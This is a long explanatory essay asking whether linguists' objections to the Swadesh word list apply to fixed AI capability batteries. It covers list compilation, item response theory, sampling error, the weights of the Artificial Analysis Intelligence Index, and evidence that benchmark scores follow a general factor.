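# Comparing AI model families with a small fixed set of test items: do the objections to the Swadesh list apply?

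## How fixed word lists and fixed test batteries make comparisons

A Swadesh list is a fixed list of 100 to about 200 basic meanings, such as "water" and "hand". To compare languages, linguists collect each language's word for every meaning on the list. The American linguist Morris Swadesh compiled the first of these lists around 1950, and linguists have argued about their contents ever since. People who test AI models similarly give every model a fixed set of questions and tasks, called items, and combine the scores into one figure. Such a set is called a capability battery. One of its uses is to compare model families, which are models from one developer or one line of descent, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Anthropic's Claude. The question is whether the linguists' objections to the Swadesh list also apply to these batteries, and how the choice of items affects the results.

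In both fields, giving every subject the same items keeps differences in the items from being mistaken for differences between the subjects. If two languages are compared on the same word list, a difference between them cannot arise because one fieldworker asked about kinship and another about the weather. A small set also saves time. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) compared multiple models under several hardware limits. The full benchmarks would have taken about 200 days, while one random subset, used for every configuration, took about seven. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) offers a fixed subset of 40 tasks that needs 17% of the runs of the full evaluation. Across 25 tested entries, the subset ranking agreed with the full ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.94 (1 would mean identical rankings), so only about 9 of the 300 pairs were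 ordered differently.

### The Swadesh list

Linguists were compiling lists of meanings long before Swadesh. *Towards a history of concept list compilation in historical linguistics* (List, 2018) traces the practice back to at least the 18th century, when scholars collected words for the same meanings in many languages so that they could compare them systematically. The list in *Lexico-statistic dating of prehistoric ethnic contacts* (Swadesh, 1952) has 200 meanings after some pruning, from "all", "and" and "animal" to "ye", "year" and "yellow". Many entries include a note clarifying the meaning. "Day" is the opposite of night and not a measure of time, "tooth" is a front tooth and not a molar, and "to scratch" is what one does with the fingernails to relieve an itch. Shorter versions and rival lists followed.

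Swadesh wanted meanings that were "universal and non-cultural", referring to things found anywhere in the world and familiar to every member of a society, not only to specialists. His rules were to find one simple equivalent for each meaning, to prefer a single word to a phrase even if the word's meaning was somewhat broader, and to leave out any meaning that had no single equivalent.

Swadesh hoped to use his list to date languages without written records. To find a rate of word loss, he compared older and younger stages of the same language and counted how many slots still held the same word. Old English and modern English, about 1,000 years apart, agreed in 85% of slots, and classical Latin and modern Spanish, about 2,000 years apart, in 70%. Since 85% of 85% is 72%, the two cases fitted a single steady rate rather well. This dating method, called glottochronology, drew heavy criticism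 soon after he proposed it, as List notes. Lexicostatistics, the wider practice of measuring how much basic vocabulary languages share, did not depend on it. *Error Bars for Lexicostatistical Estimates* (Maxwell and McMillan, 2024) lists several uses of lexicostatistics: judging how closely two languages are related or whether they are related at all, drawing family trees that bear on prehistoric migrations, and estimating how many communities could read one Bible translation.

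Present-day methods of computing language trees are far more elaborate than Swadesh's arithmetic, but they still start from a list of meanings. Snee, Ciucci and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Grounds for Beautiful Trees?*, divide the work into five steps:

1. compile the list of meanings;
2. translate each meaning into each language;
3. judge which of the words in a slot are cognates, words that descend from the same ancestral word;
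4. code those judgements as numbers;
5. compute a tree from the numbers.

The third step takes the most linguistic skill. Cognates don't always look alike. English "tooth" and French "dent" come from the same ancestral word, but recognizing this requires knowing the regular sound changes. A cognate also counts only if it is the ordinary word for the meaning in question. The German word for "dog" is "Hund", and English has the cognate "hound", but the ordinary English word is "dog", so the slot counts as a mismatch.

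Suppose a linguist has filled 100 slots for languages A and B and finds cognates in 70 of them. In the simplest coding, each of those slots gets a 1 and each of the other 30 gets a 0, so the two languages have a cognate percentage of 70. (Swedish and German, for example, have 69.5% on a 200-meaning list.) This percentage means little without another to compare it with. Suppose a third language, C, has cognates with A in 52 slots and with B in 48. A simple tree-building procedure first joins the closest pair, A and B, and treats them as one group, which shares an average of 50% with C. The tree shows C branching off before A and B split. Newer programs use the full table of which language has which cognate in which slot, because two pairs of languages can have the same percentage but share different words.

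Swadesh's clock would also convert the 70% into a date. If A and B each keep 85% of their words per 1,000 years, and lose them independently, they will share 72% after 1,000 years apart and 70% after roughly 1,100. But Swadesh listed measured retention rates as low as 76%, and at that rate, 70% implies a split only about 650 years ago. Unlike the observed percentage, the date depends on an assumption about how languages lose words, and much of the dispute over lexicostatistics has been about such assumptions.

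### A capability battery

Comparing models with a test battery takes similar steps: choosing the items, administering them, scoring the responses, weighting the scores and ranking the models. A current example is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The items range from exam-like questions to long assignments that a model carries out with software tools.

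Giving the test items to a model corresponds to translating the word list, except that the model produces its own answers, while a linguist has to choose the words for a language. Artificial Analysis gives all models the same prompts and evaluation criteria, and repeats some items three or five times because a model may answer differently on each attempt. Scoring the answers corresponds to judging which words are cognates. Much of the battery is scored pass or fail, by a software test or by comparison with a reference answer, but other AI models judge some parts.

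Weighting has no real counterpart in Swadesh's procedure, which counts each slot once. In the index, each category makes up a quarter of the total. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, gives the scores for Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Their plain average is 26.05, and the published total is 26.0. The last step is to rank the models by their totals.

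The index weights its categories equally, but individual items count for different amounts. One science evaluation has 40 problems and one general evaluation has 1,000 questions, yet each makes up 10% of the index, so one of the science problems counts as much as 25 of the general questions. The index contains more than 5,000 items, but 55% of the total score depends on only 367 of them, which make up the five evaluations (out of nine) that have 100 tasks or fewer.

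### The item response model

A plain average treats every item within an evaluation alike. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, point out that the way of combining item scores is a choice in its own right, separate from the choice of items and from the scoring of each response. Their alternative comes from educational testing, where psychologists have long used item response theory to take account of how items differ. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that a model answers an item correctly:

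P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. When they are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering it correctly. Discrimination is positive and sets how steeply the probability rises around that point.

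On an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5, a model of ability 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly. For a model of ability 1, the exponent is −1.5, exp(−1.5) is 0.22, and the chance is 1/1.22, or 82%. If the discrimination is lowered to 0.5, the weaker model still has a 50% chance, but the stronger one has only 62%. The gap shrinks from 32 points to 12, so a tester would need many more of these low-discrimination items to tell the two models apart.

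Testers estimate a and b from a table of right and wrong answers by a calibration panel, the models that have already taken the test. Hofmann and colleagues used a panel of 102 language models. They then kept each item's a and b fixed and looked for the ability that best explained a new model's pattern of answers. An item's difficulty therefore means its difficulty for models like those on the panel, which may differ from what a human examiner would have guessed.

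*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) defines ability as performance within a stated domain and test procedure, and warns against reading it as general intelligence. Ability also depends on what the answer key counts as correct. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a "correct" answer is a safe response to a prompt, so a model with a high θ is one that reliably gives safe responses. The same paper tested whether the discrimination parameter, a, could be dropped from the formula so that all items discriminate equally. The simplification failed on all eight benchmarks, with discrimination varying about tenfold within each.

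The statistical model leaves out guessing, though even a very weak AI model will be right about a quarter of the time on questions with four options. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) also fits a three-parameter version with a floor for each item. With a floor of 25%, a 5% chance of success becomes about 29%. A deeper simplification is that each AI model has only one ability, θ. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that an AI model with a higher θ therefore has a higher predicted chance of success on every item. If one family is better at law and another at chemistry, no values of θ can represent that, and each family's θ will depend on the mix of law and chemistry items in the battery.

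The formula also shows a drawback of giving every model the same items. The information that an item supplies about a model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when the model has a 50% chance of success. At a 95% chance, it falls to about a fifth of its maximum. A fixed set therefore best measures models whose ability is close to the difficulty of its items. An adaptive test avoids this problem by choosing items for each model during the test. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares the two designs. In its comparison, the fixed subset is ready to use immediately and is the same for every model, but it is expected to give less accurate results for some of them.

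### Relatedness and ability

Despite these parallels, the two instruments support different inferences. A word list has no answer key. German "Hund" and English "dog" are both correct words for the animal, and a linguist learns something only from whether they share an origin. With a test battery, the tester learns how often each model's answers matched the key.

Two models that each answer 50 of 100 items correctly have the same score even if they have no correct answers in common, so equal scores don't indicate whether one model was built from the other. If both models fail an item by naming the same non-existent book, the battery records two zeros. Yet that item may be the best evidence in the set of a common origin, since unrelated models would seldom invent the same title. Methods for tracing common origin exist for AI models too. PhyloLM draws family trees of models from their outputs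 on a fixed set of prompts, and it needs no correct answers.

Historical linguists compare languages to discover which ones belong to the same family, whereas capability testers usually know each model's developer from the start and compare families to see which does better.

An objection to inferring descent from a fixed set of items does not necessarily apply to measuring ability with one, or vice versa. An item that every model fails is useless for ranking the models, but their wrong answers might still help group them by descent. Easily borrowed words make neighbouring languages look related, which is a serious fault in a list meant to detect relatedness. The nearest equivalent in a test battery is a skill that one developer copied from another. This does not distort a measurement of ability, because the model that acquired the skill really has it.

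### What a short list costs

Any short list is imprecise, even a well-chosen one. If a model has an even chance of getting each of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). For 100 items that is 0.05, or 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval around a score of 50% runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving the error takes four times as many items. The same formula applies to cognate percentages, with the observed proportions in place of 0.5 × 0.5. In the worked example of 70 cognates in 100 slots, these are 0.7 × 0.3, and the 95% interval runs from 61% to 79%.

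With margins this large, many comparisons that linguists would like to make are inconclusive. On a 200-meaning list, Swedish shares 87.4% with Danish, 84.2% with Norwegian and 80.0% with Faroese, and Maxwell and McMillan calculate that these data are not enough to determine which of the three is closest to Swedish. Their test may be a little too strict, because it treats the percentages as if they came from separate samples when all three are based on the same meanings.

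That overlap is a further advantage of a fixed common set. Suppose one model solves 50 of 100 items and another solves 60. If they took different tests, the standard error of the difference would be 7 points, so the 10-point gap would be weak evidence that the second model is better. If they took the same test, and the second model solved everything the first did plus ten more items, the standard error would be only 3 points. For real pairs of models, it usually falls between these two values.

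With very small test sets, even the error bars become unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with a known true accuracy and checked how often the standard 95% interval contained it. With 100 items, it did so 92.5% of the time. On a 15-problem mathematics competition that some testers use as a benchmark, a model with a perfect score gets a standard error of zero, as if it were certain to solve the next problem. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other intervals, including the Wilson interval, that do not shrink to zero width after a perfect score.

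Whether the 5 points matter depends on what the score is supposed to describe. A 2026 publication from the US standards institute, summarised in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If we care only about these 100 items, and the model always answers them the same way, its score has no sampling error. The 5 points apply when someone treats the items as a sample and draws a conclusion about similar questions. Nearly everyone who cites a benchmark does this, as does a linguist who infers a language's history from 100 of its words.

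The remedy for the battery is to add more items, though this has drawbacks. Word lists reach a limit sooner. Swadesh doubted that anyone could find more than about 300 suitable meanings, and Maxwell and McMillan say that a longer list has less sampling error but lets in more loanwords and new coinages, which make the comparison of each pair of words less trustworthy.

This arithmetic does not account for the quality of the items. The formula assumes that they are a random draw from a larger stock, but neither Swadesh nor the makers of AI batteries chose theirs at random. A badly chosen list of 1,000 items would measure the wrong thing precisely. The two objections considered here are therefore separate from the question of length. The objection from judgement is that Swadesh picked his meanings by intuition, so a comparison may reflect his choices as well as the languages. The objection from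 missing equivalents is that some meanings have no single clear word in some languages, so the linguist must either leave the slot empty or fill it with a word that does not quite match.

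## Choosing word-list items by judgement

### From 215 meanings to 100

Swadesh revised his list many times. The page *Swadesh, Morris* in Concepticon, an online catalogue of meaning lists, has 13 versions under his name, dated from 1950 to 1971. The first version had 215 meanings. His article announced 225, a misprint that, as List points out, many later writers repeated without counting. By 1952 Swadesh had cut the list to 200 because some meanings had proved "unsatisfactory for many language groups". In 1955 he cut it to 100, keeping 93 of the 200 meanings and adding seven, among them "moon", "knee" and "horn". A final version, with 100 meanings and only slight corrections, came out in 1971, after his death.

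*Investigations in item stability* (2012), a master's dissertation from the University of Edinburgh, collects the reasons Swadesh gave for removing items from his list in 1955. He considered "snow", "ice", "sea" and "salt" too dependent on where and how people live. He cut "wife" because some languages use the same word for "woman", and "river" and "lake" because either might share a word with "water". He cut "leg" and "back" because some languages don't clearly separate them from neighbouring body parts. He also cut meanings that some languages express with an affix instead of a separate word, such as "and" and "because", or tend to express by imitating a sound.

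The definitions changed as well. In 1950 "child" meant a son or daughter. In 1952 it meant a young person, explicitly not a relative, and a 1955 list gave no explanation. List found six meanings that the 1952 list defines more narrowly than the 100-item list does. "Burn", for example, at first meant only what a fire does. The later list has just "burn", which the Russian linguist Sergei Starostin took to mean setting fire to something. Many languages have different words for the two, so linguists who believe they are using the same list may choose different words for the same item.

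### The objection as an argument

About how he found the meanings in the first place, Swadesh wrote very little. "It was not difficult to form a list", he remarked in 1952, and he named the kinds of words it held: parts of the body, numerals, things in nature, simple activities. Critics have objected to this ever since. Their objection can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Swadesh chose the meanings by intuition.
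2. Other linguists could have chosen differently and defended their choices equally well.
3. Their lists would have given different results.
4. Therefore, results from Swadesh's list partly reflect Swadesh, and not only the languages.

Few dispute that Swadesh relied on intuition. He had reasons for removing items, but the anthropologist Harry Hoijer showed in 1956 that Swadesh applied them unevenly. He removed "and" because some languages express it with an affix, but kept "who", "all" and "not", which have the same problem. He removed "wife" because it might duplicate "woman", but kept "this" and "that", which might also duplicate each other, and "skin" and "bark", which have the same root in some languages. Hoijer added that nobody could know in advance which meanings languages would express by imitating sounds often enough to justify removing them.

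The Edinburgh dissertation concludes that nobody can check Swadesh's selection by repeating it, because he never described a procedure. His meanings may still be the best available, but someone would have to show that independently. There is also some confusion about what he chose them for. Later linguists have usually taken the list to contain the meanings whose words are hardest to replace, but for his clock Swadesh needed words that languages replace at a steady rate, which need not be a slow one.

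### Lists built from data

Linguists have made several other defensible choices. In 1964 Aharon Dolgopolsky published a list of 15 meanings for deciding whether some languages that might be very distantly related were worth comparing. For each meaning, he counted how many separate roots the languages of one family use. If they all use the same root, there is no sign that any of them has replaced it since they split. Ten roots imply at least nine replacements. By repeating the count in many families, he could estimate how rarely the word for each meaning is replaced without needing written records, which most languages lack.

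The Leipzig–Jakarta list, by Uri Tadmor, Martin Haspelmath and Bradley Taylor, has 100 meanings and emphasizes resistance to borrowing. Specialists in 41 languages supplied words for 1,460 meanings and judged how likely each word was to be a loan. Each meaning then received four scores, for its resistance to borrowing, the number of languages that had a word for it, and the simplicity and age of those words. The simplicity score was included because of meanings like "the day after tomorrow". Languages seldom borrow a word for that, but only because they can make one from words they already have.

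Tadmor and colleagues multiplied the four scores, so a single low score reduces the result sharply. A meaning with 0.9 on all four gets 0.66, while one with three perfect scores and a 0.5 gets only 0.5. The list consists of the 100 meanings with the highest products. It shares 62 meanings with Swadesh's 100, and the other 38 include "ant", "navel", "bitter" and "yesterday".

Holman, Wichmann and colleagues (2008), in *Advances in automated language classification*, asked how many of Swadesh's 100 meanings were needed. They first had to measure how stable each one was. Wichmann (2009), in *State of the art of the Automated Similarity Judgment Program*, outlines the method, which used word lists from 245 languages. Within each genus, a group of closely related languages such as the Germanic ones, the team calculated the proportion of language pairs whose words for a given meaning matched. They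 corrected this proportion for chance resemblance and took a weighted average over the genera.

A common way to correct for chance is to subtract the chance rate from the observed rate and divide by one minus the chance rate. If 45% of pairs match and 4% would match by chance, the result is (0.45 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04), or about 43%. That is close to the highest score, 42.8 for "louse". "Two" (39.8) and "water" (37.4) came next. The lowest scores were for "hot" (11.6), "lie" (11.2) and, far below the rest, "small" (6.3). Even the highest scores are below 50, probably in part because a computer program judged matches by comparing sounds, so it could miss two words with a common ancestor that had come to sound very different.

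The team then used the ranking to make lists of different lengths, always keeping the most stable meanings, and checked how well the resulting distances between languages agreed with two expert classifications. The list of 40 meanings matched the classifications better than any shorter list and at least as well as any longer one. It also did better than Dolgopolsky's 15 meanings and a list of 35 supposedly very stable meanings by another Russian linguist, Sergei Yakhontov.

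So 60 of Swadesh's 100 meanings added nothing measurable, at least for this method and on average across the world. The comparison somewhat favours the other 40, because the team selected meanings whose words match within accepted groups of languages and then scored the list on how well it recovered accepted groups.

### What the compiler still decides

All these lists have an explicit method, yet they disagree. Yakhontov's 35 meanings and the 40 of Holman and colleagues have 24 in common, out of 51 that are on one list or the other, which Concepticon's *Yakhontov 1956 35* records as a similarity of 0.47. Yakhontov included "know" and "tail", which are 93rd and 86th in the stability ranking of Swadesh's 100. Data settle how a meaning scores once someone has decided what to score, on which candidates and in which languages, and those decisions are still a matter of judgement. (The same is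 true when AI testers let the past answers of models select their test items.)

A list of meanings chosen for stability may differ greatly from one chosen for resistance to borrowing. Wichmann found no correlation between the two properties among Swadesh's 100 meanings, and *Investigations in item stability* found no strong relationship among 67 meanings that its author scored by a method close to Dolgopolsky's. Wichmann allows that the borrowing data, from only 36 languages, may be insufficient. The better choice depends on the purpose. The linguist Marisa Lohr, whom the dissertation discusses, would choose very stable meanings to look for the first signs of kinship, but to calculate degrees of relatedness she would prefer meanings that are found everywhere and that languages replace at similar rates.

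The pool of candidates also limits the outcome. Holman and colleagues could only keep or drop items Swadesh had already picked. The 1,460 candidates for the Leipzig–Jakarta list came from a 1949 dictionary of synonyms in the main Indo-European languages, by way of an intermediate list. To avoid relying on experts' selections, Dellert and Buch used dictionaries of languages from across northern Eurasia to rank more than 5,000 concepts in *Using Computational Criteria to Extract Large Swadesh Lists for Lexicostatistics*. A concept ranked high if the words for it were short and the differences between those words followed the overall distances between the languages.

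Swadesh's 100- and 200-item lists combined contain 207 meanings, and 95 of them were among the top 207 in this ranking. About eight would be expected by chance. This suggests that Swadesh's intuition was good, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because Dellert and Buch set the balance between their two criteria to capture as many of his meanings as possible. Even so, more than half of his meanings fell outside the top 207.

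The choice of languages also affects which words look basic. The ranking by Dellert and Buch puts "ice" among the first 100 concepts and "snow" among the first 150, though Swadesh had rejected both as not universal enough. In northern Eurasia they are basic words. The Leipzig–Jakarta sample has a different slant, as its compilers suspected that the specialists who volunteered tended to work on languages with many loanwords.

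Wichmann lists a comparison of Old World and New World rankings as a check on whether meanings have a stability of their own. Holman and colleagues report that the rankings were consistent. Individual families can still differ greatly from the general pattern. *Towards identifying the optimal datasize for lexically-based Bayesian inference of linguistic phylogenies* (Rama and Wichmann 2018) ranks meanings separately for each family by counting cognate classes, the separate sets of cognates for a meaning. "Tail" has one class in 30 Mayan languages, the fewest possible. In 52 Indo-European languages it has 24 classes and is among the 14 least stable of 208 meanings. "Liver" is seventh in the worldwide stability ranking but in the least stable fifth for Mayan. A compiler who had worked only on Mayan languages could have used sound data and still produced a rather different list.

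The 40-item list was partly selected by hand. It leaves out "rain", "kill" and "bark", which were 24th, 25th and 40th in its own ranking, and includes "new", "dog" and "sun", which were 41st to 43rd. The likely reason is that "rain", "kill" and "bark" overlap in many languages with "water", "die" and "skin", which are all on the list. That would be a sensible decision, much like the one Swadesh made about "wife" and "woman".

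### Whether a different list gives a different tree

The percentage of shared words depends on the list. Swadesh and his colleague Robert Lees estimated that languages keep about 86% of the words on the 100-item list over 1,000 years, but only about 80% on the 200-item list. Two languages that separated 1,000 years ago should therefore share about 74% of the shorter list (0.86 × 0.86) and 64% of the longer one, so percentages from the two lists are not comparable. But if switching to the longer list lowers every pair's percentage by about ten points, the order of the pairs stays the same, and so does the language tree.

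The evidence on trees themselves comes mainly from Rama and Wichmann. For each of five language families with a reasonably reliable expert tree, they built one tree from the single most stable meaning, another from the two most stable, and so on up to the full list. They then compared each computed tree with the expert tree by looking at sets of four languages. For example, the experts might group language A with B and C with D, while the computed tree groups A with C. The error is the share of sets that the computed tree groups differently, excluding sets on which the experts are undecided. The table gives the list length with the lowest error.

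| Family | Languages | Meanings available | Length with lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austronesian | 96 | 210 | 203 |
| Indo-European | 52 | 208 | 130 |
| Uto-Aztecan | 31 | 100 | 100 |
| Mayan | 30 | 100 | 61 |
| Mixe-Zoque | 10 | 100 | 100 |

In most of these families the error fell steeply over about the first 50 meanings and then more slowly. The differences near the minimum may be partly noise, but none of the five families had its lowest error with 40 meanings. Large families needed more meanings than small ones, and Rama and Wichmann suggest aiming for about 33 cognate classes for every language in the tree. Mayan is the exception to the pattern that more meanings are better, since its fit got worse beyond 61. Rama and Wichmann attribute this to heavy borrowing among the Mayan languages, especially of the less stable words.

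This doesn't directly contradict the finding that 40 meanings are enough, because the methods differed. Holman and colleagues measured word similarity automatically and averaged over the world, whereas Rama and Wichmann used experts' cognate judgements and a more demanding statistical method, one family at a time. The average also hides large differences between families. Wichmann reports that the correlation between the automated distances and a standard classification was 0.98 for Mixe-Zoque and 0.93 for Indo-European, but only 0.26 for Austronesian, which needed nearly all of its 210 meanings in the later study.

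So different lists do give different results for some families and some branches. But these experiments vary the length of the list more than who compiled it, and every list starts with the most stable meanings and adds others in order of decreasing stability. None of these studies ran the most direct test of the objection, which would be to have several linguists each choose 100 meanings freely and then compare the resulting trees.

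### Keeping the unstable meanings

Paul Heggarty, a linguist who has worked on the languages of the Andes, objects to the trend towards shorter lists. In his view, compilers lose information when they discard unstable meanings, because the contrast between stable and unstable meanings is evidence about how languages are related.

An invented example shows why. A word list has 100 stable meanings and 100 unstable ones. Languages A and B share 40% of the words for the stable meanings and 20% for the unstable ones. For languages C and D, these percentages are reversed. Both pairs share 30% of the full list, so the total doesn't distinguish them, though they probably have different histories. Common descent produces the pattern in A and B, because inherited words survive longest for stable meanings. C and D look more like neighbours that have borrowed from each other. A linguist who used only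 the stable meanings would see 40% for A and B and 20% for C and D, and might conclude that C and D are simply more distantly related than A and B.

Linguists have made such divisions in several ways. One is to treat Swadesh's 100 meanings of 1955 as a high-ranking group and the rest of the 200 as a low-ranking one. April McMahon, Heggarty and two colleagues used another in their 2005 study of Andean languages, *Swadesh sublists and the benefits of borrowing*. As List explains, one of their sublists contains meanings whose words languages tend to keep and linguists can readily reconstruct for the ancestral language, and the other contains meanings that do poorly on both counts. Because the sublists are deliberately different, they can disagree without either being wrong, and a disagreement is a finding about contact or descent.

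Wichmann did not find a link between stability and borrowing, which complicates this. If languages borrow stable and unstable words equally often, borrowing alone should produce similar percentages in both halves, not the reversed pattern of C and D. The comparison would still be useful, because only descent should produce a clear surplus in the stable half. But the signal would be weaker, and with 100 meanings in each half, a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

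The short core also has advantages. Holman and colleagues estimate that unrelated languages have, on average, borrowed words from each other for no more than one or two of the 40 meanings, so loans seldom mislead anyone who uses it. It is much quicker to collect, which let the project cover more than 2,000 languages. The disagreement is partly about aims, as Heggarty recognises in *Beyond Lexicostatistics* when he complains that lexicostatistical methods have been used for two very different types of inquiry. Forty meanings may be enough for a rough classification of the world's languages, but the discarded meanings are among the most useful for deciding whether two neighbouring languages are related or have only borrowed from each other.

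### When a subjective choice does harm

The objection is therefore right that Swadesh chose his meanings by judgement and could have chosen others. But this weakens a particular result only if another reasonable list would change it. English and German look like close relatives on any of the lists described here. The finer branches of the Mayan tree do depend on the list, and a linguist who stops at 61 meanings gets a better tree than one who uses all 100. The standard list also makes sign languages look more closely related than they are, because their signs for meanings such as "you" and "nose" are often just pointing.

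The alternative lists have to be plausible. A list filled with words for church furniture could change the result without revealing any fault in the original. The lists should also be reasonably independent, which is hard to arrange. The 40-item list is a selection from Swadesh's 100, and most of Yakhontov's meanings are Swadesh's too, so if all three give the same tree, the agreement may come partly from Swadesh's choices in the 1950s. The Leipzig–Jakarta list is a better check because its compilers started from a different pool of candidates and scored them on different grounds.

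## Whether the choice of test items changes how AI models rank

The objection to Swadesh's choices applies to AI testing almost unchanged. Readers can usually confirm from a battery's documentation that its makers chose the items by judgement. It is harder to know whether another defensible choice would rank the models in a different order, but AI testers have better evidence on this than linguists do, because dozens of models have been tested on many of the same benchmarks.

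### Where judgement enters a current index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index makes a good test case because the firm publishes its recipe. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October with these components and weights:

| Category | Evaluation | Main content | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Routine work across several business apps | 5% |
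| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks in a terminal | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 | Hard physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual accuracy (10%) and not making up answers (5%) | 15% |
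| General | HLE-Diamond | Expert questions, half reasoning and half knowledge | 10% |

The division into four equal quarters is a convention, and so are the weights within each quarter. AA-Briefcase counts three times as much as AutomationBench-AA, but a company that mainly wants to automate routine office work could reasonably reverse that. Someone who worries more about invented answers than about gaps in knowledge might swap the weights of the two parts of AA-Omniscience, which would help families whose models more readily decline to answer when they lack the information.

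The coding and science categories also overlap. Each includes a Terminal-Bench evaluation, in which a model works by typing commands into a terminal, and together these two evaluations make up a quarter of the index. A model family trained heavily for terminal work therefore gains in both categories, and halving the weight of coding would remove only part of its advantage.

Some of the decisions are about how to score the items. The AA-Briefcase result is an Elo rating, calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. To convert it to a share of the maximum score, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A lead of 200 rating points is therefore worth 10 points on this evaluation and 1.5 on the index. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth 3 index points, so the divisor acts as a second weight. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets no credit for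 a task if it breaks any of the task's prohibitions, however much of the work it has done. Deducting only part of the credit would help models that finish more tasks but take less care.

The index is mainly in English and mainly text. Artificial Analysis tests speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately and leaves them out of the total, so a family that is unusually good at Swahili does not score higher for it.

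The firm gives reasons for its choices, as Swadesh did for removing "snow" and "salt". In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because leading models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. It added more realistic tasks and gave more weight to private test sets, to stop developers from gaming the results. These reasons are sensible, but another team could accept them all and still choose a different list.

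Changing the category weights can move a model's score by several points even though its answers stay the same. By the category scores that Raschka gives, Mistral Large 4 would score 30.9 instead of 26.0 if knowledge work made up half the index and the other categories a sixth each. If science made up half, it would score 21.7. Its rank might not change, however, because other models' scores would also move. If the science items are hard for every model, for example, giving them more weight would lower all the scores.

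### What a standard error leaves out

A standard error is calculated as if the items were drawn at random from a larger stock, so it does not cover the tester's choice of that stock. For it to cover that choice, someone would first have to define a population of tasks, such as everything that paying customers asked AI models to do in 2026, and then draw items from it at random. The items in the Intelligence Index are not a random sample of any set of tasks that a user would want to know about. Each evaluation's creators wrote or collected tasks that they thought worth testing, and several selected for difficulty. CritPt uses 40 hard problems out of 70, and the firm that makes the index removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy.

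To find out how the choice of evaluations affects how models rank, testers have to change it, by using other benchmarks, leaving some out or altering the weights, and then compare the rankings. Treating the nine evaluations as a sample doesn't help much, because an error bar based on how widely a model's scores vary between them would only show how much the results might change if the same people picked nine more evaluations in the same way.

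### If one ability drives every score

A good reply to the objection is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. This may be due to a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. If so, almost any broad battery mostly measures that factor, and two batteries with no items in common could still rank the models alike.

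A formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that any two benchmarks, once put on a common scale, have a correlation of r across models. Two testers each add up k benchmarks, with none in common. The correlation between their totals is then

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine benchmarks each and r = 0.6, the totals correlate at 0.93. As the testers add benchmarks, the shared part of the scores accumulates, while the peculiarities of each benchmark largely cancel out. If r is only 0.2, the totals correlate at 0.69, and the choice of battery matters a good deal.

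Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested how well real scores fit this picture. They started with the release documents of well-known models, followed up every rival model those documents mentioned, and filled gaps from public leaderboards. They kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 model-benchmark pairs (23.3%) had a score.

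To find out how many dimensions the scores have, the researchers hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, describing each model by one underlying number, then two, and so on. Two numbers gave the smallest error. They also examined the largest blocks of the table with no missing scores, and in every block two dimensions accounted for more than 90% of the variation between models. This second result is weaker than it looks because the blocks are small. The block with the most benchmarks has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and five dimensions are always enough to describe all the variation between six models, however many benchmarks they take.

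The first of the two dimensions looks like a general factor. All 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction and to a similar extent. The newest large models score highest on it, and small or old models score lowest. The second dimension has long-context and coding benchmarks at one end and competition mathematics and web-search tasks at the other, and it does not follow overall strength.

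In another experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on each of 43 benchmarks after removing all the other benchmarks in its category. For example, they predicted a mathematics score without any other mathematics scores. The errors did not measurably change. If that holds generally, a tester who leaves a whole category out of a battery loses less information about it than one might expect.

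### Five benchmarks in place of 133

Zeng and Papailiopoulos next looked for a small core of benchmarks from which their prediction method, BenchPress, could recover the rest. They built it up one benchmark at a time, always adding the one that reduced the error most. The first five were:

- GPQA Diamond, the science questions that Artificial Analysis later dropped
- Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert questions
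- Codeforces, a rating for competitive programming
- MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects
- ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles

With these five scores for each model, the median error over the whole table was 3.93 points. A core restricted to cheap benchmarks had a median error of 4.55 points.

The median error of 3.93 somewhat understates BenchPress's typical error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they say that the figure is not an estimate for other data. They also count the five known scores as predictions with zero error. Models in the table have 31 scores on average, so up to 16% of the errors are zero for this reason. If the share is that high, 3.93 is about the 40th percentile, not the median, of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict.

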